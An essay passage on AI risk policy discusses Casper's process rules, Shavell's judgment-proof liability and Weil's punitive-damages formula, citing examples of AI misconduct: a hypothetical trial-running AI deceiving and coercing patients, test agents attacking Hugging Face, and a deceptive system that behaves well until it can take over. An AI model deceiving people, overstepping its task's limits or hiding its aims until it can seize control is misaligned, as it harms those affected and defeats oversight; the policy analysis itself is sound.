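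Agreement among experts on the odds of extinction would not have shown that they were right. Weather forecasters learn to give accurate odds because they soon find out whether it rained, but nobody gets that feedback about extinction. Nuclear experts broadly agreed that a reactor would melt down about once in a million years, until Rasmussen's team calculated a rate 50 times higher.

Even so, disagreement among experts doesn't always prevent a decision. In the invented table of policies, safety tests are the best choice at both 3% and 0.38%. A survey can show that a group's disagreements don't affect a particular rule, which may be more useful than knowing the group's average estimate.

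### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for the process rules they favour. Developers would register their models, report incidents, and describe their security and their procedures for shutting a model down. They would also assess the risks themselves and let outsiders do the same. Governments would set up research institutes and protect whistleblowers.

In February 2025, they judged that the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 objectives, while Britain and the United States had each met only one, by setting up a government institute. No country they examined had met their objective of letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. They want courts to do this because it would give a company a reason to keep up with the most careful developer.

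At present, a company can be better off if its staff never write down a danger. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who report possible defects by email, because opposing lawyers may find the message. In 1981, a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto, and the company's own records had helped the plaintiff. If the law requires every developer to document its risks, keeping no record is no longer a company's safest choice.

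Casper and colleagues answer the objection that the rules would be a burden by pointing out that leading developers had already promised many of the costliest steps, such as risk assessments. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is a good reply to anyone who has asked for more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that reduce uncertainty, so the two sides largely agree on this point.

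More reports would still do little to establish the rate of catastrophes. Suppose five developers have accumulated 20 developer-years without a catastrophe. The upper bound on the rate is then 15% a year per developer, and another three years without a catastrophe would lower it only to about 9%. The rules are more useful for revealing capabilities, mechanisms and precursors.

Information also restricts nothing unless someone acts on it. Babcock & Wilcox had Kelly's memo but took no effective action. A government can reduce the risk of inaction by deciding in advance which findings will trigger which responses. *Dark Speculation* discusses a proposal by the AI policy analyst Holden Karnofsky that developers commit to shutting a model down if it shows certain dangerous capabilities. Such commitments allow the evidence collected under a rule to trigger action, but someone still has to choose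 the threshold without frequencies to base it on.

### Liability and the limits of what a company can pay

Liability is the main tool that applies after harm occurs, and it spares lawmakers who can't estimate a risk from having to specify precautions in advance. A company that must pay for whatever harm it causes has a reason to use its own knowledge and buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

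The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 that liability deters too little when the damage a company might cause exceeds its assets, because the company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The expected damage would fall by $500 million a year, from $1 billion, so the precaution is worth up to that much to society. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion. Its expected loss would fall from $10 million a year to $5 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $5 million a year. If the precaution costs $50 million a year, the developer won't buy it, although it would reduce expected damage by ten times its cost.

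The developer also gains nothing by making the disaster smaller. Halving the damage from $1 trillion would save society $500 billion, but the company would go bankrupt either way, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains. When Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability in 1957, it created a similar gap between the damage a company could cause and what it would have to pay.

Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer could pay more than the developer and might demand precautions. But EconoFact reports that the largest AI companies already struggle to buy as much cover as they want. An insurer can go bankrupt too, and it also has no frequencies on which to base its price.

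Shavell thought liability worked better where companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and regulation worked better where companies can't pay for the harm they cause or can escape being sued. AI developers know far more than regulators and could cause far more harm than they could pay for, which is an argument for using both liability and regulation.

### Punitive damages for smaller harms

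In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way to apply liability to harms too large for any company to pay for. When an AI system causes a smaller harm related to a possible catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has money.

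Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into joining, and several of them fall ill and sue. The developers presumably thought the system was safe, and they were lucky that it revealed the problem in a way that people could survive. Each patient's punitive damages would be

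S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that the company could never pay for. If the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, N is $10 billion. CP is the patient's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss from harms that the company can pay for. A patient who lost $1 million of a $100 million total would get 1% of N, or $100 million, before the last adjustment.

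That adjustment reflects how much precautions against the patient's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The elasticity for the patient's injury, EP, is 1 if precautions that halve the patient's expected harm would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all the harms that the company can pay for. A patient whose injury had a fifth of the average elasticity would receive $20 million instead of $100 million.

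CT has to include the chance that no smaller harm occurs. Suppose a system has a one in ten chance of doing $1 billion of such harm and otherwise does none, so the expected harm is $100 million. If CT is $100 million, total punitive damages are ten times N when the harm occurs. The company pays only one time in ten, so it expects to pay N, as Weil intends. But he also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done. CT would then be $1 billion, the damages would total N, and the company would expect to pay only a tenth of N.

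The sums can also become too large to collect. Weil gives the example of a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction. If we value eight billion lives at $10 million each, N is $80 billion, which some developers could pay. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, N is $8 trillion, and the developer is again judgment-proof because it can't pay the punitive damages.

Whether the proposal would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends mainly on whether the smaller harms are true precursors. In the invented plant with 98 injuries from falls and 2 from gas leaks, preventing falls does nothing to prevent an explosion, so the elasticity for falls is zero. If preventing leaks reduces the risk of an explosion in proportion, the two workers injured by leaks would share all the punitive damages, and the owner would have a strong reason to repair the pipes. A court that ignored elasticity would attach 98% of the punishment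 to falls, and the owner could avoid most of it by installing handrails. The formula therefore corrects the mistake BP's managers made at Texas City, but only if the court knows how explosions start.

For AI, the elasticity depends on which precaution the developer chooses. OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by cutting its tests off from the internet more securely, but the agents would have been just as willing to attack. It could also have trained them to give up on impossible tasks, which might have reduced other dangers too. A court would have to predict which precaution a company in that position would take and how much that precaution would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Weil suggests researchers could estimate both the risk and the elasticities by testing models, but nobody has yet shown that such tests can measure them.

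The worst case is a precaution that removes the warning signs without reducing the danger, such as a developer training away only the clumsy deceptions that lead to lawsuits. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk, and said this was why the formula should give elasticity so much weight. In a LawAI piece, he also accepted that it is hard to use liability to address uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. A system that behaves well until it can take over, for example, would cause no smaller harm to punish beforehand.

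This is a reason to doubt that liability can be the main protection against these harms. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argued against three researchers who saw liability as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. His case is fairly strong for cyberattacks, where small intrusions share many steps with large ones. It is weakest for a deceptive system and for a biological attack that leaves no trace until it succeeds.

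Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raised further objections. Related smaller harms may be hard to find, and courts would estimate the relationship ad hoc. Developers might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in precautions. The awards might also violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional, but in the clinical-trial example they could be 100 times the compensation.

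Trout would instead charge developers before any harm occurs. Each developer would pay the government a fee for every large training run, based on the estimated risk of disaster, and could lower the fee by making its models safer. The risk estimates would rely on expert surveys rather than on small incidents. Developers would take part in these surveys, but the government could ignore a developer's own estimates when setting that developer's fee.

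To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Experts give their own estimate and predict what the others will say, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts put a risk above 1% when the group had expected only 15% to do so, those experts earn a bonus. Under certain conditions, honesty is the best strategy for each expert if they believe that most of the others are honest. But the method compares experts only with one another, so it would also reward an honest mistake that was more common than they expected. Trout acknowledges that a government, like a company, could not compensate anyone for human extinction, so the fee could work only as a deterrent against that danger.
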